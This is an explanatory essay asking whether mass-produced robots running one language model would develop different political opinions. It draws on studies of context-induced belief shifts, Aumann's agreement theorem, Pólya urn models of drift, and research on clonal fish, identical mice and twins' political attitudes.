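# Would Robots Built to the Same Design Hold Different Political Opinions?

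## What "the same design" and "a genuine opinion" mean

Robots from the same production line usually run copies of the same software, and a growing number of them can hold a conversation. Whether they would disagree about politics as people do, or all give the same opinion, depends on how much the copies share and on what counts as an opinion.

Suppose a thousand robots of the same design leave one factory on the same day for different homes, shops and clinics. A year later, an interviewer asks each robot whether the tax on high incomes should rise, whether the country should admit more migrants, and whether a robot should have legal standing of its own. Their answers might match almost word for word. If they differ, we would want to know whether the differences reflect what each robot experienced that year or only some random step inside each machine.

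A thousand robots is a small number by current standards. By May 2026, the firm 1X had opened a Californian factory with capacity for 10,000 humanoid robots in its first year (Los Angeles Times, *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California*, 2026). Its home robot can talk and learn new skills. That autumn, the Chinese firm PrimeBOT produced its 10,000th personal robot two weeks after its 5,000th (Zhang, *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, 2026).

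### How a language model works, and how it gets into a robot

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Its *architecture* is the design of its network, meaning the parts and how they connect, before any training. Most current models use an architecture called the transformer. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how a transformer turns each fragment into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer pulls in information from earlier in the text, and another layer combines and enriches it. After the last block, the model converts the numbers into a probability for each possible next fragment. The program draws one fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This partly random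 draw is called *sampling*, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is.

An untrained blueprint produces gibberish. A model's behaviour comes from its *weights*, the numbers inside the network. Large models have billions of them. The weights start as random values, and the *seed* is that random starting point. In training, the developer runs the network over an enormous amount of text, compares each prediction with the fragment that followed, and adjusts the weights to make the right fragment slightly more likely. Further training then makes the model respond more like a helpful assistant.

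The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. A running copy is an *instance*. Its *context* is all the input it has when it answers, such as instructions, the conversation so far and any retrieved notes. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed while the model runs, so if a year of experience has changed a robot, the change is usually in its *memory*, a record that the instance keeps of its own past and reads again later. A *persona* is a character or background that instructions assign to an instance, such as a cheerful nurse or a retired sergeant.

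Such a model can serve as a robot's reasoning system, as Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 does. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call it a "high-level brain for robots". It talks with people, interprets the scene and plans the steps of a task, while a separate model turns images and instructions into motion. Google DeepMind (2026) also offers a movement model that runs on the robot itself. The reasoning model would answer the interviewer's question about tax, so experiments on chatbots are relevant to robots.

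### Four senses of "the same design"

People use the phrase for at least four situations, which run here from the loosest to the strictest:

- Same architecture only. Two developers take one blueprint and train it on different text, towards different manners. Anything that training sets can differ, political leaning included.
- Same architecture and data, different seed. One developer runs the same training twice from different random starts. The two sets of weights will differ number by number. How far the answers differ is a matter for experiment.
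- Same weights, different contexts and memories. Two instances run from one file, but one has spent its year in a clinic and the other on a farm. Instructions, assigned personas, documents and stored conversations can all vary.
- Same weights and same context. Only the sampling can vary, along with tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic, which Beckmann and Butlin judge too small to change the content of what the network represents.

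The thousand robots leave the factory with the same weights and the same context, and a year later only their contexts differ.

Context alone can change a model's political answers. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, put 51 political survey questions to several models, gave them long texts by or about conservative and progressive figures to read, and asked again. Grok 4 switched sides on 27.2% of the questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%, though neither model's weights changed. Random sampling would probably have produced some of these switches even if the models had read nothing in between. But sampling cannot explain why the share of switches generally grew with the length of the reading for the conservative texts.

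Exact duplicates can also give different answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason five times about the same case, such as whether a given player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each passage of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers was due to which passage the model had produced. Each passage became part of the context for the answer that followed, so two duplicates stop being exact duplicates at the first sampled word that differs.

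In *New in Draft*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a more thorough divergence. A robot person named Shriya duplicates herself. One copy works as a scientist while the other stays at home with an infant, and over time their memories, values, skills and personalities grow different. Schwitzgebel assumes that experience rewrites the mind. A robot with fixed weights and a growing file of notes is a much weaker case for divergence, and it is not obvious that notes can have the same effect.

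### Beliefs, values, interests and preferences

An answer to a question about a tax can rest on several things. A factual belief is about how the world is, such as that the tax would raise revenue or that it would drive firms abroad. A value is about what matters, such as that equality is worth some loss of growth. An interest is whatever would leave the holder better or worse off, whether or not the holder has noticed. A political preference is a choice among options open to a public authority, and it can draw on all three.

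Two robots could therefore share every value and still disagree about the tax if only one had read the trade statistics. They could also share every belief and value but benefit from different policies. For example, a law that protected only medical robots would benefit the robot in the clinic but not the one on the farm.

Interests are the doubtful item on the list. Beckmann and Butlin cite the philosopher Chris Register's point that an entity needs some baseline of coherent desires before it can have coherent interests, and so before anything can benefit or harm it. The question about legal standing therefore presupposes more than the question about tax, because a robot might have something like a belief about revenue without having anything to gain or lose.

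### Tests of a genuine opinion

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, supplies most of a usable standard. He writes "belief*", with an asterisk, for a state that behaviour defines and that carries no commitment about consciousness. A language model has belief* in a statement if it consistently produces the statement when somebody asks directly, often produces it when it bears on another subject, rarely produces its denial, draws the obvious consequences, and keeps to all this unless new evidence comes in. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, offers a general account that takes in desires, hopes and trust, so the approach can cover preferences as well as beliefs. For political opinions it needs two additions, one about conduct and one about where the view came from. That gives five tests:

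1. The opinion survives rewording and repetition.
2. It fits the holder's other views.
3. It guides what the holder does.
4. It responds to reasons.
5. No user or instruction simply assigned it.

In early 2025 Schwitzgebel found that ChatGPT 4.5 could not keep to a view on whether waffles are better than eggs. It favoured one, then the other, and sometimes declined to choose. Newer models are much steadier, at least on matters of fact. Smolin and Wilder asked nine models about 500 cases in each of three fields, framing the request in 16 different ways. The fields were kidney disease screening, Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They then inferred a single number from some of a model's answers, read it as a degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, which is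 good evidence of steadiness and coherence. However, each of these questions had a true answer that could keep a model's responses consistent, and a view on migration has no such answer to anchor it.

Conduct has to be measured separately because a questionnaire records only stated positions. Geng and colleagues asked models whether they supported a ban on single-use plastics, for example, and separately gave them a task that involved choosing utensils. After Grok 4 did its own web research on political topics, its stated positions shifted in 10.8% of cases and its actions in 24.7%.

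It is hard for an opinion to be both steady and open to reasons. An opinion isn't genuine if nothing can change it or if anything can, so it matters what changes it. In another part of the same study, one model tried to talk another out of its position on moral dilemmas and on whether to comply with risky requests. GPT-5 reversed itself in 72.7% of cases when the persuader relied on information and in 64.4% when it relied on the positions of elites. The open model GPT-OSS-120B reversed itself in 24.4% of cases under either method. A model that weighed reasons should be swayed much more by evidence than by a prominent name.

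The test about assignment is the hardest to apply. If an owner tells a robot to speak as a retired sergeant who votes conservative, its answer on the tax reflects the instruction. But all the model's other dispositions came from training, much as people's come from upbringing, so a view can be genuine even if it came from outside. A workable check is to remove the instruction and see whether the robot still holds the view. This check fails if a developer deliberately trained a party line into the weights, and that case remains borderline.

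### Believers or characters

Philosophers disagree about whether anything behind the answers believes them. On the dispositional view, nothing further has to lie behind a sufficiently robust pattern. Schwitzgebel's example is a nurse's assistant robot. Somebody moves the pills while it is away. The robot rolls to the drawer where it left them, tells others that the pills are there, and starts a search when it finds the drawer empty. People will naturally say that it believed the pills were in the drawer. (Schwitzgebel himself thinks that belief in the full sense also involves conscious experience, hence the asterisk.)

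In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested for such representations directly. When they pushed a network's internal activity along directions that track truth, its later behaviour changed reliably, but those internal signals were only moderately coherent.

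The rival view is that a model plays characters. It can continue a text as a physician, a Shakespearean villain or a conspiracy theorist, so a political answer may reveal only the part it is playing. Jonathan Birch goes further, in an argument that *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) presents in order to reject. Successive replies may come from data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas, connected only by the transcript, so Birch concludes that the lasting companion is an illusion that users project.

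Keeling and Street reply that the character exists in the exchange between user and model, which is not where Birch looks for it. They argue that the character is real if attributing beliefs to it predicts the exchange better than describing the machinery does. Their argument depends on a theory they do not try to prove, that something has a mind if treating it as having one yields successful predictions.

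A sufficiently stable character could pass all five tests whichever side is right, so we can compare the robots' answers without settling this dispute, though we would need to settle it to count those answers as votes.

### Who holds the opinion

The main candidates are the weights, the instance and the persona, and they give very different head counts.

If the opinion belongs to the weights, the thousand robots are one opinion-holder with a thousand bodies. Beckmann and Butlin report the standard objections to this view, which are that the same weights produce very different behaviour in different contexts and that they do not change during a conversation as a mind would.

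David Chalmers prefers something closer to the instance. In the abstract of his Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs", tied to threads of conversational memory rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. A thousand robots, each with a year of its own memory, would then be a thousand separate holders of opinions. Beckmann and Butlin argue for a related view on mechanical grounds, because attention carries internal states forward through a conversation, including some that the transcript does not show. For instance, when the model Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a signal for "rabbit" was active before it began the line.

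They also take the persona seriously as a holder of opinions. They use "persona" to mean a stable profile of values and traits that a network tends to settle into, not just any role that somebody assigns. The helpful assistant is the default. On one version of this view, all of a model's activity in one persona belongs to a single mind. The thousand robots would then be one holder as long as they all stayed in the assistant persona, and a robot that drifted out of it would be a separate holder.

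Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on such drift. They took a conversation in which the open model Qwen 3 32B had come to talk like a conscious being, and edited the stored internal record of its earlier replies without changing any of the words. Asked ten times who it was, the unedited model answered "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one answered "language model" every time. They call the result preliminary, but it suggests that a persona depends on more than the wording of the conversation.

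Some doubt that the question of how many thinkers are present has an answer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Personal Identity*, Pruss imagines ten computers that run the same intelligent program on the same input, while an eleventh corrects any that deviates. The case for counting ten thinkers is about as good as the case for counting one. Pruss concludes that robots cannot be persons, because the number of persons present must be a matter of fact. One can reject that conclusion and still find it hard to say how many thinkers there are. A fleet of robots that merged their memories every night would raise this problem in practice.

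Asking the machines won't help either, because training can change their answer. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open models about another deployment with identical weights, context, goals and preferences, and asked whether it was the same self. Fewer than 1% of the responses were yes. After training on 1,200 short dialogues in which "I" meant the weights, 70% were. When the dialogues used "I" to mean the running process instead, none were.

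A better approach is to test what predicts a model's answers. Smolin and Wilder forecast a model's answer about a case from other answers, which followed either the same passage of reasoning or a different passage by the same model. Answers that followed a different passage had some predictive value, but those that followed the same passage generally predicted better, sometimes by a wide margin. By that measure, a belief depends partly on the model's weights and partly on the instance.

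## Why identical minds might agree, and how they could come to differ

Economists and mathematicians have long asked how reasonable people can keep disagreeing when they start from the same opinions or look at the same evidence. Some of their theorems imply that such people cannot. The theorems assume ideal reasoners, and neither people nor robots are ideal, but robots built as copies almost automatically meet one of the assumptions that are hardest to satisfy. Other mathematics, about how earlier experiences shape later ones, shows how the same robots could end up anywhere on the political scale.

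### Aumann's agreement theorem

The theorems describe agents who reason by Bayes' rule. Such an agent starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives to a claim before it has any evidence. For each piece of evidence, the agent multiplies the odds on the claim by how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false. The resulting probability is the *posterior*.

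In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior cannot have different posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge. Something is *common knowledge* when both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other can make their posteriors common knowledge by stating them, and restating them whenever they change, without revealing any evidence.

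An agent's information sorts the possible states of the world into groups that the agent cannot tell apart. Suppose the clinic robot's and the farm robot's figures are both common knowledge, and the clinic robot's is 70%. Then both robots know that the true state lies in a certain set, which is made up of whole groups of the clinic robot's. The clinic robot's figure is 70% in each of those groups, so the average over the set is 70%. The same set is also made up of whole groups of the farm robot's, and the farm robot's figure is the same in each of them, so it must equal that average too. Both figures are therefore 70%.

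The robots can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In Aumann's counterexample, there are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and each robot estimates the probability that the true state is 1 or 4. The clinic robot can tell only whether the state is in 1–2 or 3–4, and the farm robot can tell only whether it is 4. If the true state is 1, the clinic robot's probability is 1/2 and the farm robot's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. However, the farm robot cannot rule out state 3, in which the clinic robot would not know the farm robot's probability.

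The robots can close this gap by talking. The farm robot announces 1/3, which rules out state 4. If the true state were 3, the clinic robot would now drop to zero. It repeats 1/2 instead, so the farm robot rules out state 3 and also moves to 1/2. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such exchanges always end in identical posteriors after a limited number of steps. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents this result alongside Aumann's.

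The conversation can be short even when each side has a year of experience to convey. *The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, proves that two agents need to exchange only about 1/ε² bits to agree within a margin ε, with high probability. For a margin of ten percentage points, that is on the order of a hundred bits, however much each agent knows. Aaronson also showed that agents with limited computing power can imitate the process, though the procedure takes far too many steps to be practical.

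### Two robots and twenty reports

Suppose both robots start out thinking a policy has a 50% chance of working. Each report they read has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. A favourable report is 1.5 times as likely if the policy works as if it does not (0.6 divided by 0.4), so it multiplies a robot's odds that the policy works by 1.5, and an unfavourable report divides them by 1.5.

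The clinic robot reads ten reports, of which seven are favourable. Three of these cancel the three unfavourable ones, and the remaining four raise the odds from even to 1.5⁴ to 1, or about 5.06 to 1, which is a probability of about 84%. The farm robot reads ten different reports, of which only three are favourable, and its odds fall to about 1 to 5.06, or about 16%. Neither robot has made a mistake, but an interviewer who met them now would record a sharp disagreement. If they pool their reports, they have ten favourable and ten unfavourable, and both return to 50%.

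The robots would not need to exchange the reports themselves. From a figure of 84%, each could work out that the other had seen four more favourable reports than unfavourable ones, then multiply the two sets of odds and get the same answer. Aumann describes a harder case, in which two people toss a coin of unknown bias and neither knows how many tosses the other has seen. A person who gives heads a two-thirds chance may have seen one toss or four. Their estimates should still move closer together, but they need several rounds of announcements to agree.

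Overlapping evidence is a more practical danger. If the same three favourable reports had reached both robots, the combined evidence would be seven favourable reports and ten unfavourable ones, and the right answer would be about 23%. If the robots multiplied their odds without checking for duplicates, they would both wrongly settle on 50%. Machines that draw on the same few news services would face this problem constantly.

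### Why copies come close to a common prior

For people, the doubtful assumption is that they share a common prior. Aumann cites an argument by the economist John Harsanyi that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. This is hard to test because no two people have always had the same information.

Aaronson argues that if two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, perhaps a career or a kindergarten teacher. They had the same prior before that influence, so the later difference is just a difference in experience. Differences can eventually be traced back to genes, which do vary between people. Even then, Aaronson asks how much confidence an opinion deserves if other genes would have produced the opposite one.

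For copied robots, the regress stops at the factory, because they all left it with the same weights and the same context. This shared starting point is the closest thing to Harsanyi's condition that anyone has built.

One of Aumann's explanations for human disagreement is that people suspect each other of systematic bias. This also doesn't apply to copies, because a robot has no reason to think its copy is more biased by training than it is. But their agreement is less informative, because a bias in the weights affects both robots and exchanging figures will not expose it.

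Two networks trained from different seeds have different weights, so they may also have different priors. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about agents with different priors who watch the same stream of data, and it applies to these networks by analogy. If neither agent rules out anything the other considers possible, each assigns probability one to their forecasts of the whole future converging as they see more data.

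QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an open economics course, follows a sceptic and an optimist who watch the same coin. The sceptic starts by giving heads an 11% chance and the optimist 89%, while the coin lands heads 65% of the time. The gap between their forecasts starts at 78 percentage points and shrinks to 24 after 20 tosses and about one after 600. For a coin with a fixed bias, a related result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, guarantees that the forecasts converge. Their full ranges of belief about the coin merge more slowly. On a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, the distance between them falls from 0.99 to 0.23 over the 600 tosses.

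The condition about possibility matters because the distance stays at 1 forever when each agent is certain of something the other rules out and no finite amount of data can prove either wrong. A developer could cause this by training an unshakeable conviction into one network but not the other.

### Weak points in the assumptions

In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Harvey Lederman identifies four conditions that Aumann's proof uses but his short statement leaves out. It must be common knowledge which prior the agents share, that each updates by Bayes' rule, that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it, and that the agents update only on truths. Lederman shows by example that weakening any one of these conditions can let two agents with the same prior publicly disagree.

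The first condition is a problem for robots because an owner could have retrained the farm robot, or an intruder could have altered it. Even if neither has happened, the clinic robot may be unable to rule it out, which would give it grounds to discount the farm robot's reports. A little doubt does not necessarily invalidate the result, since *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) extends Aumann's theorem to approximate common knowledge.

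Self-locating beliefs raise a further difficulty for copies that seldom troubles people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains that these beliefs concern one's own position in the world rather than the world in itself, as in "I am the robot in the clinic." Michael Caie proved in *Agreement Theorems for Self-Locating Belief* that Aumann's theorem can fail once agents hold such beliefs. Two agents may have the same prior and know everything about what the other knows, yet still give different probabilities to an ordinary fact about the world. They differ only in which of the two each knows itself to be.

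Caie also proved that agreement returns under certain extra conditions, so the disagreement is not inevitable. His result is unlikely to explain why two robots disagree about tax, but it could matter for questions on which a robot treats its own existence as evidence, such as how many robots like it the factory has made.

### Whether language models update this way

Modern models can do the arithmetic if they reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models an invented scientific task with eight classes of protein, six possible experiments, and the exact probability of each result for each class. Without reasoning, the models' posteriors were far from correct. With reasoning, recent open models computed them almost exactly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled a version with no exact formula once it could run code. The two-robot calculation is much easier,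 so a capable model that knows each report is 60% reliable should get it right.

In another test, more directly relevant to copies, they asked three models for the probabilities of related political, economic, technological and social events, and checked whether the answers followed basic rules of probability, such as that the chances of all possible outcomes add up to one. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Asking the questions in a single chat reduced the failure rate to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

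Copied robots are like the separate chats. The file they share holds a disposition to produce probabilities that depend on how a question comes up, rather than one consistent table of prior probabilities. Two copies can be sure of having the same prior only when they face the same question in the same context.

Copies with the same bad habit will tend to make the same mistake, so a failure to follow Bayes' rule does not by itself make them disagree. They disagree when the mistake depends on something that varies from copy to copy. For example, Filbry and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave evidence more or less weight according to its position in the context. Two robots that read the same twenty reports in different orders could therefore reach different figures.

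The length of a robot's history may also matter. In the games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models updated their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way in early rounds, but less so as play went on, and their updates also became smaller. If that holds for robots that have had long conversations, the clinic robot might hardly react when the farm robot finally shares its reports.

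Instructions can change how a model updates its beliefs. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models could imitate motivated reasoning by giving less weight to later evidence that contradicted earlier evidence. However, no model, large or small, followed Bayes' rule exactly, even when the prompt asked for it. Two copies with different personas might therefore draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

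A model may also estimate the facts well but fail to use that estimate in its forecast. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights on evidence that arrived over several turns. Larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity, but they were not reliably better at predicting what would happen next.

These experiments are all easier than politics in one respect, because somebody has specified how the evidence relates to the truth. Real policy reports have no specified reliability, such as 60%, so each robot has to judge the source. That judgement depends partly on the shared weights and partly on what the robot has already read.

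### How identical robots drift apart

In the two-robot example, what a robot reads does not depend on what it already thinks. The Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya, models the case where it does. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, returns it, and adds another of the same colour.

Red balls represent experiences that favour a policy, black balls represent experiences that count against it, and the share of red balls represents the robot's leaning. A robot that leans slightly towards the policy might search for news using the words that supporters use, find favourable coverage, save it to its notes and base its next search on those notes. An owner who enjoyed the robot's remarks and gave it more material like them would have a similar effect.

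The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, and the next draw is red with a chance of two in three. The chance of two reds is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. The chance of two blacks is also one third, and so is the chance of one of each. After any number of draws, every possible split is equally likely. Each urn eventually settles near a fixed share of red, and that share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

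A thousand robots that worked like this would end up spread evenly across the scale, with about a hundred in each tenth of it. Two chosen at random would differ by a third of the scale on average. Because they all started the same and followed the same rule, their differences would come only from chance in their early draws.

How far the urns spread apart depends on how many balls they start with. With ten balls of each colour, about two thirds of the urns settle between 39% and 61% of one colour. With a hundred of each, about two thirds settle between 46% and 54%. A model trains on so much text that a year of notes could be like a few balls added to a very full urn. But the shifts that Geng and colleagues found after long reading suggest that text in the context can have far more influence than its share of everything the model has read would imply.

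The urn model also assumes that feedback is exactly proportional to the leaning. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes a model of a recommendation system with one user and two items, where the strength of feedback can vary. If feedback is weaker than proportional, the user's clicks even out between the items, and if it is stronger, the user eventually clicks on only one. Robots with weak feedback would likewise drift back to the middle, while those with strong feedback would split into two camps.

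Without feedback, the urns converge. If each new ball has a fixed 60% chance of being red, whatever the urn contains, every urn approaches 60% red and its starting contents stop mattering. The policy reports are similar. Suppose the policy does work and a thousand robots each read ten reports of their own. About 633 will end up above 50%, 201 exactly at 50%, and 166 below it. After a hundred reports each, only about 17 will still be below 50%.

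So it matters a great deal who or what selects a robot's information. A fleet that receives a random sample of the evidence should lose most of its factual disagreements over time, but if what each robot reads depends on its own leaning, the differences become permanent.

### When a fleet pools its learning

Manufacturers have good reason to pool what their robots learn, because once one robot works out how to open an awkward door, the others can use the same method. If the pooled material includes political experience, each robot's experience affects the whole fleet, and the robots' political leanings move together.

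Partial pooling can also have this effect. Crimaldi, Dai Pra and Minelli (2014), in *Fluctuation Theorems for Synchronization of Interacting Pólya's urns*, studied a group of urns in which the chance of adding a red ball is αZ + (1 − α)Zⱼ, where Zⱼ is the urn's own share of red, Z is the average share across the group, and α is the weight given to the average. The urns evolve independently when α is zero, but any α above zero makes them all converge on the same share, even in a group of two. *Synchronization of Reinforced Stochastic Processes with a Network-based Interaction* (2016) reviews work that found the same convergence when urns draw from the combined pool with some probability and otherwise from themselves.

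But weak sharing works very slowly. When α is below one half, the typical gap between an urn and the average shrinks in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of draws. If α is 0.1, the number of draws has to grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap. When α is above one half, a fourfold increase is enough. Robots that shared only a little could therefore stay divided for their whole working lives.

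Luck partly determines where the group settles. In a group of a thousand urns that each start at 1:1, the luck mostly averages out, and the common share nearly always lands within about two percentage points of 50%. If the whole fleet instead shares a single urn, with one draw at a time, the share can settle anywhere, just as it can in one robot's urn, and every robot's opinion follows it. A company would run much the same risk if it copied one pioneer robot's notes to all the others. The fleet would look unanimous, but it would amount to far fewer independent voters than its size suggests, and its opinion would depend on what happened to the pioneer in its first few weeks.

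### Shared facts and conflicting goals

Even if everyone agreed on the facts, many political questions would remain open. Aumann's theorem concerns the probability of an event, and no probability can settle whether equality is worth some loss of growth. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that if AI gave everyone more accurate beliefs, political disputes might be more about conflicting values and interests and less about facts.

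Copies start with the same values as well as the same prior. If two of them agree on how much revenue a tax would raise and how much it would reduce growth, and they weigh revenue against growth in the same way, they will favour the same rate. Their values could still diverge, as in the urn model, if experience changes what a robot cares about. But copies could also come into conflict without any such drift.

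Two copies can share the goal "keep my repair budget as large as possible" and want different things, because "my" refers to a different robot in each. If one works in a clinic and the other on a farm, a proposal to move repair money from farms to clinics helps the first and hurts the second. They can agree on every figure in the budget and still disagree about the proposal. Philosophers call such a goal indexical because its meaning depends on who holds it.

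An impersonal goal, such as "spend repair money where it prevents the most breakdowns", does not have this effect. Once both copies agree on the facts, they will rank the proposals in the same order, even if the best one leaves the farm robot without spare parts. Bostrom and Shulman make the general point that copying an AI whose goals are not indexical produces a population of agents with identical motives.

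The distinction affects behaviour even if robots have no real interests. A robot that acts on the instruction to protect its budget will argue for its budget. A robot's goals can also refer to itself without being selfish. If its main goal is to serve its owner, "my owner" is a different person for each copy. Perfectly loyal copies placed in rich and poor households could therefore disagree about the tax on high incomes, much as their owners do.

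## Evidence from clones, twins and learning robots

In the urn model, small early accidents can cause permanent differences between individuals that start out the same. Biologists have looked for such differences in animals that share a genome, political scientists have compared the opinions of identical twins, and roboticists have restarted one learning robot many times to see whether it turns out the same.

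### Clonal fish

The Amazon molly is a small, all-female freshwater fish. A female needs sperm from a related species to start her eggs developing, but her daughters are genetic copies of her. They need no parental care, so a researcher can put each one in its own tank the day it is born.

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, divided newborn clonal fish into three groups. One group of 31 lived behind sponge dividers, which let water through but kept the fish from seeing or touching each other. Another 31 spent their first week together before going behind dividers, and the other 32 spent their first four weeks together. At seven weeks, the researchers put each fish alone in a bare round tank four times and measured how far it swam in five minutes.

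Differences between individual fish accounted for about 30% of the variation in distance, a share biologists call repeatability. Most of the rest came from differences in the same fish from one trial to the next. Growing up with other fish made no clear difference. The clones varied about as much as fish of a related species that reproduces sexually.

This measure would suit the thousand robots too. If an interviewer asks each robot about the tax only once, a difference between two answers may be due to sampling. Asking each robot on several days would show how much of the variation is between robots and how much is within each one.

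To find out when the differences begin, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues photographed 26 clonal fish every three seconds during the day for their first 70 days, taking almost a million pictures of each (*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, 2022). Swimming speed already had a repeatability of 0.65 on the first day of life. Fish that were fast in the first week tended to be fast in the tenth, and the gaps between individuals widened over time. As a fish aged, its behaviour also predicted its later behaviour better.

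Feedback can explain why the differences between the fish grew, but it does not easily explain why they were already large on the first day. Something probably differed before birth, or in the few hours before the fish reached their tanks.

A larger experiment suggests that some differences between clones come from their mothers. In *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) followed 107 clones from 13 mothers for four weeks, keeping about half of them in water that carried chemical traces of a predator. Differences between mothers accounted for 66% of the variation in swimming speed, and differences between individual fish for only 6%. For time spent near a shelter, the figures were 2% and 27%. After allowing for the mother, repeatability started low and rose over the four weeks, with or without the predator traces.

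Laskowski and colleagues had found no effect of the mother, but they studied only eight, so some of the individual differences they saw on the first day may have been differences between families. The mothers' speed did not predict their daughters'. Gallagher and colleagues suspect that the mothers passed on something else, such as different amounts of nutrients or hormones, or chemical marks on the DNA.

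Copied robots have no equivalent of this, so any difference between them has to develop after they leave the factory.

### Identical mice in a shared enclosure

The mouse experiments are more informative about differences that develop later. In 2013, Freund and colleagues found that genetically identical mice grew more different from each other over time as they roamed freely in one large enclosure. *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* reports that differences in how widely the mice roamed explained 20% of the variation in the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Although the mice shared an enclosure, each one's experience of it depended on where it chose to go. It is still unclear whether the new neurons help cause the differences in behaviour or only result from them.

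For *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (2018), Körholz, Zocher and colleagues kept 40 genetically identical mice in a varied, enriched enclosure for three months and another 40 in standard cages. The enriched enclosure increased the differences between mice in some traits but not in others.

Other research groups have seen the same gradual divergence. In *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality*, identical mice in a large shared enclosure came to differ in where they spent their time and how much time they spent alone. In *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, researchers tracked 38 mice for 12 weeks. Fifteen kept roaming widely and another 15 roamed less and less. The researchers left out the eight that fitted neither pattern in order to sharpen the contrast,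 so the mice may not fall into two distinct types.

Bierbach and colleagues point out that when mice live in groups, a social hierarchy can push individuals into different roles, which makes the evidence from them harder to interpret. Their own fish developed individual differences in isolation, so individuality does not require company, at least in that species. *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* cites similar findings in genetically identical fruit flies, which develop individual differences in traits such as how they fold their wings.

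### Twins and political attitudes

The best evidence on political opinions comes from human twins. Identical twins develop from one fertilised egg and have the same genes. Fraternal twins develop from two eggs and share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins are more alike in some attitude than fraternal twins, genes are a likely reason.

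*Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (Alford, Funk and Hibbing, 2005) used data from a large study of American twins, many of them from Virginia. The twins answered "yes", "no" or "?" to 28 short phrases such as "death penalty" and "property tax". About 2,650 identical and 1,750 fraternal pairs responded to a typical phrase.

The calculation treats the correlation between identical twins as the effect of their genes plus the effect of their shared upbringing. It treats the correlation between fraternal twins as half the genetic effect plus the same effect of upbringing. The difference between the two correlations is therefore half the genetic effect, and doubling it gives the share of variation due to genes. Subtracting that share from the identical twins' correlation gives the share due to shared upbringing. The remaining variation, which is 1 minus the identical twins'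 correlation, counts as individual experience.

| Attitude | Correlation, identical twins | Correlation, fraternal twins | Share: genes | Share: upbringing | Share: individual experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property tax | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Immigration | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Average of the 28 phrases | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Overall conservatism score | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
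| Party affiliation | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

(Because of rounding, the shares may differ slightly from what the correlations give.)

The items in the first two rows are close to what the interviewer asked the robots, and in both rows the correlation between identical twins is below 0.5. The overall score is steadier because odd reactions to single phrases tend to cancel out, but its correlation of 0.65 still means that the typical gap between identical twins is about 60% of the gap between two people chosen at random.

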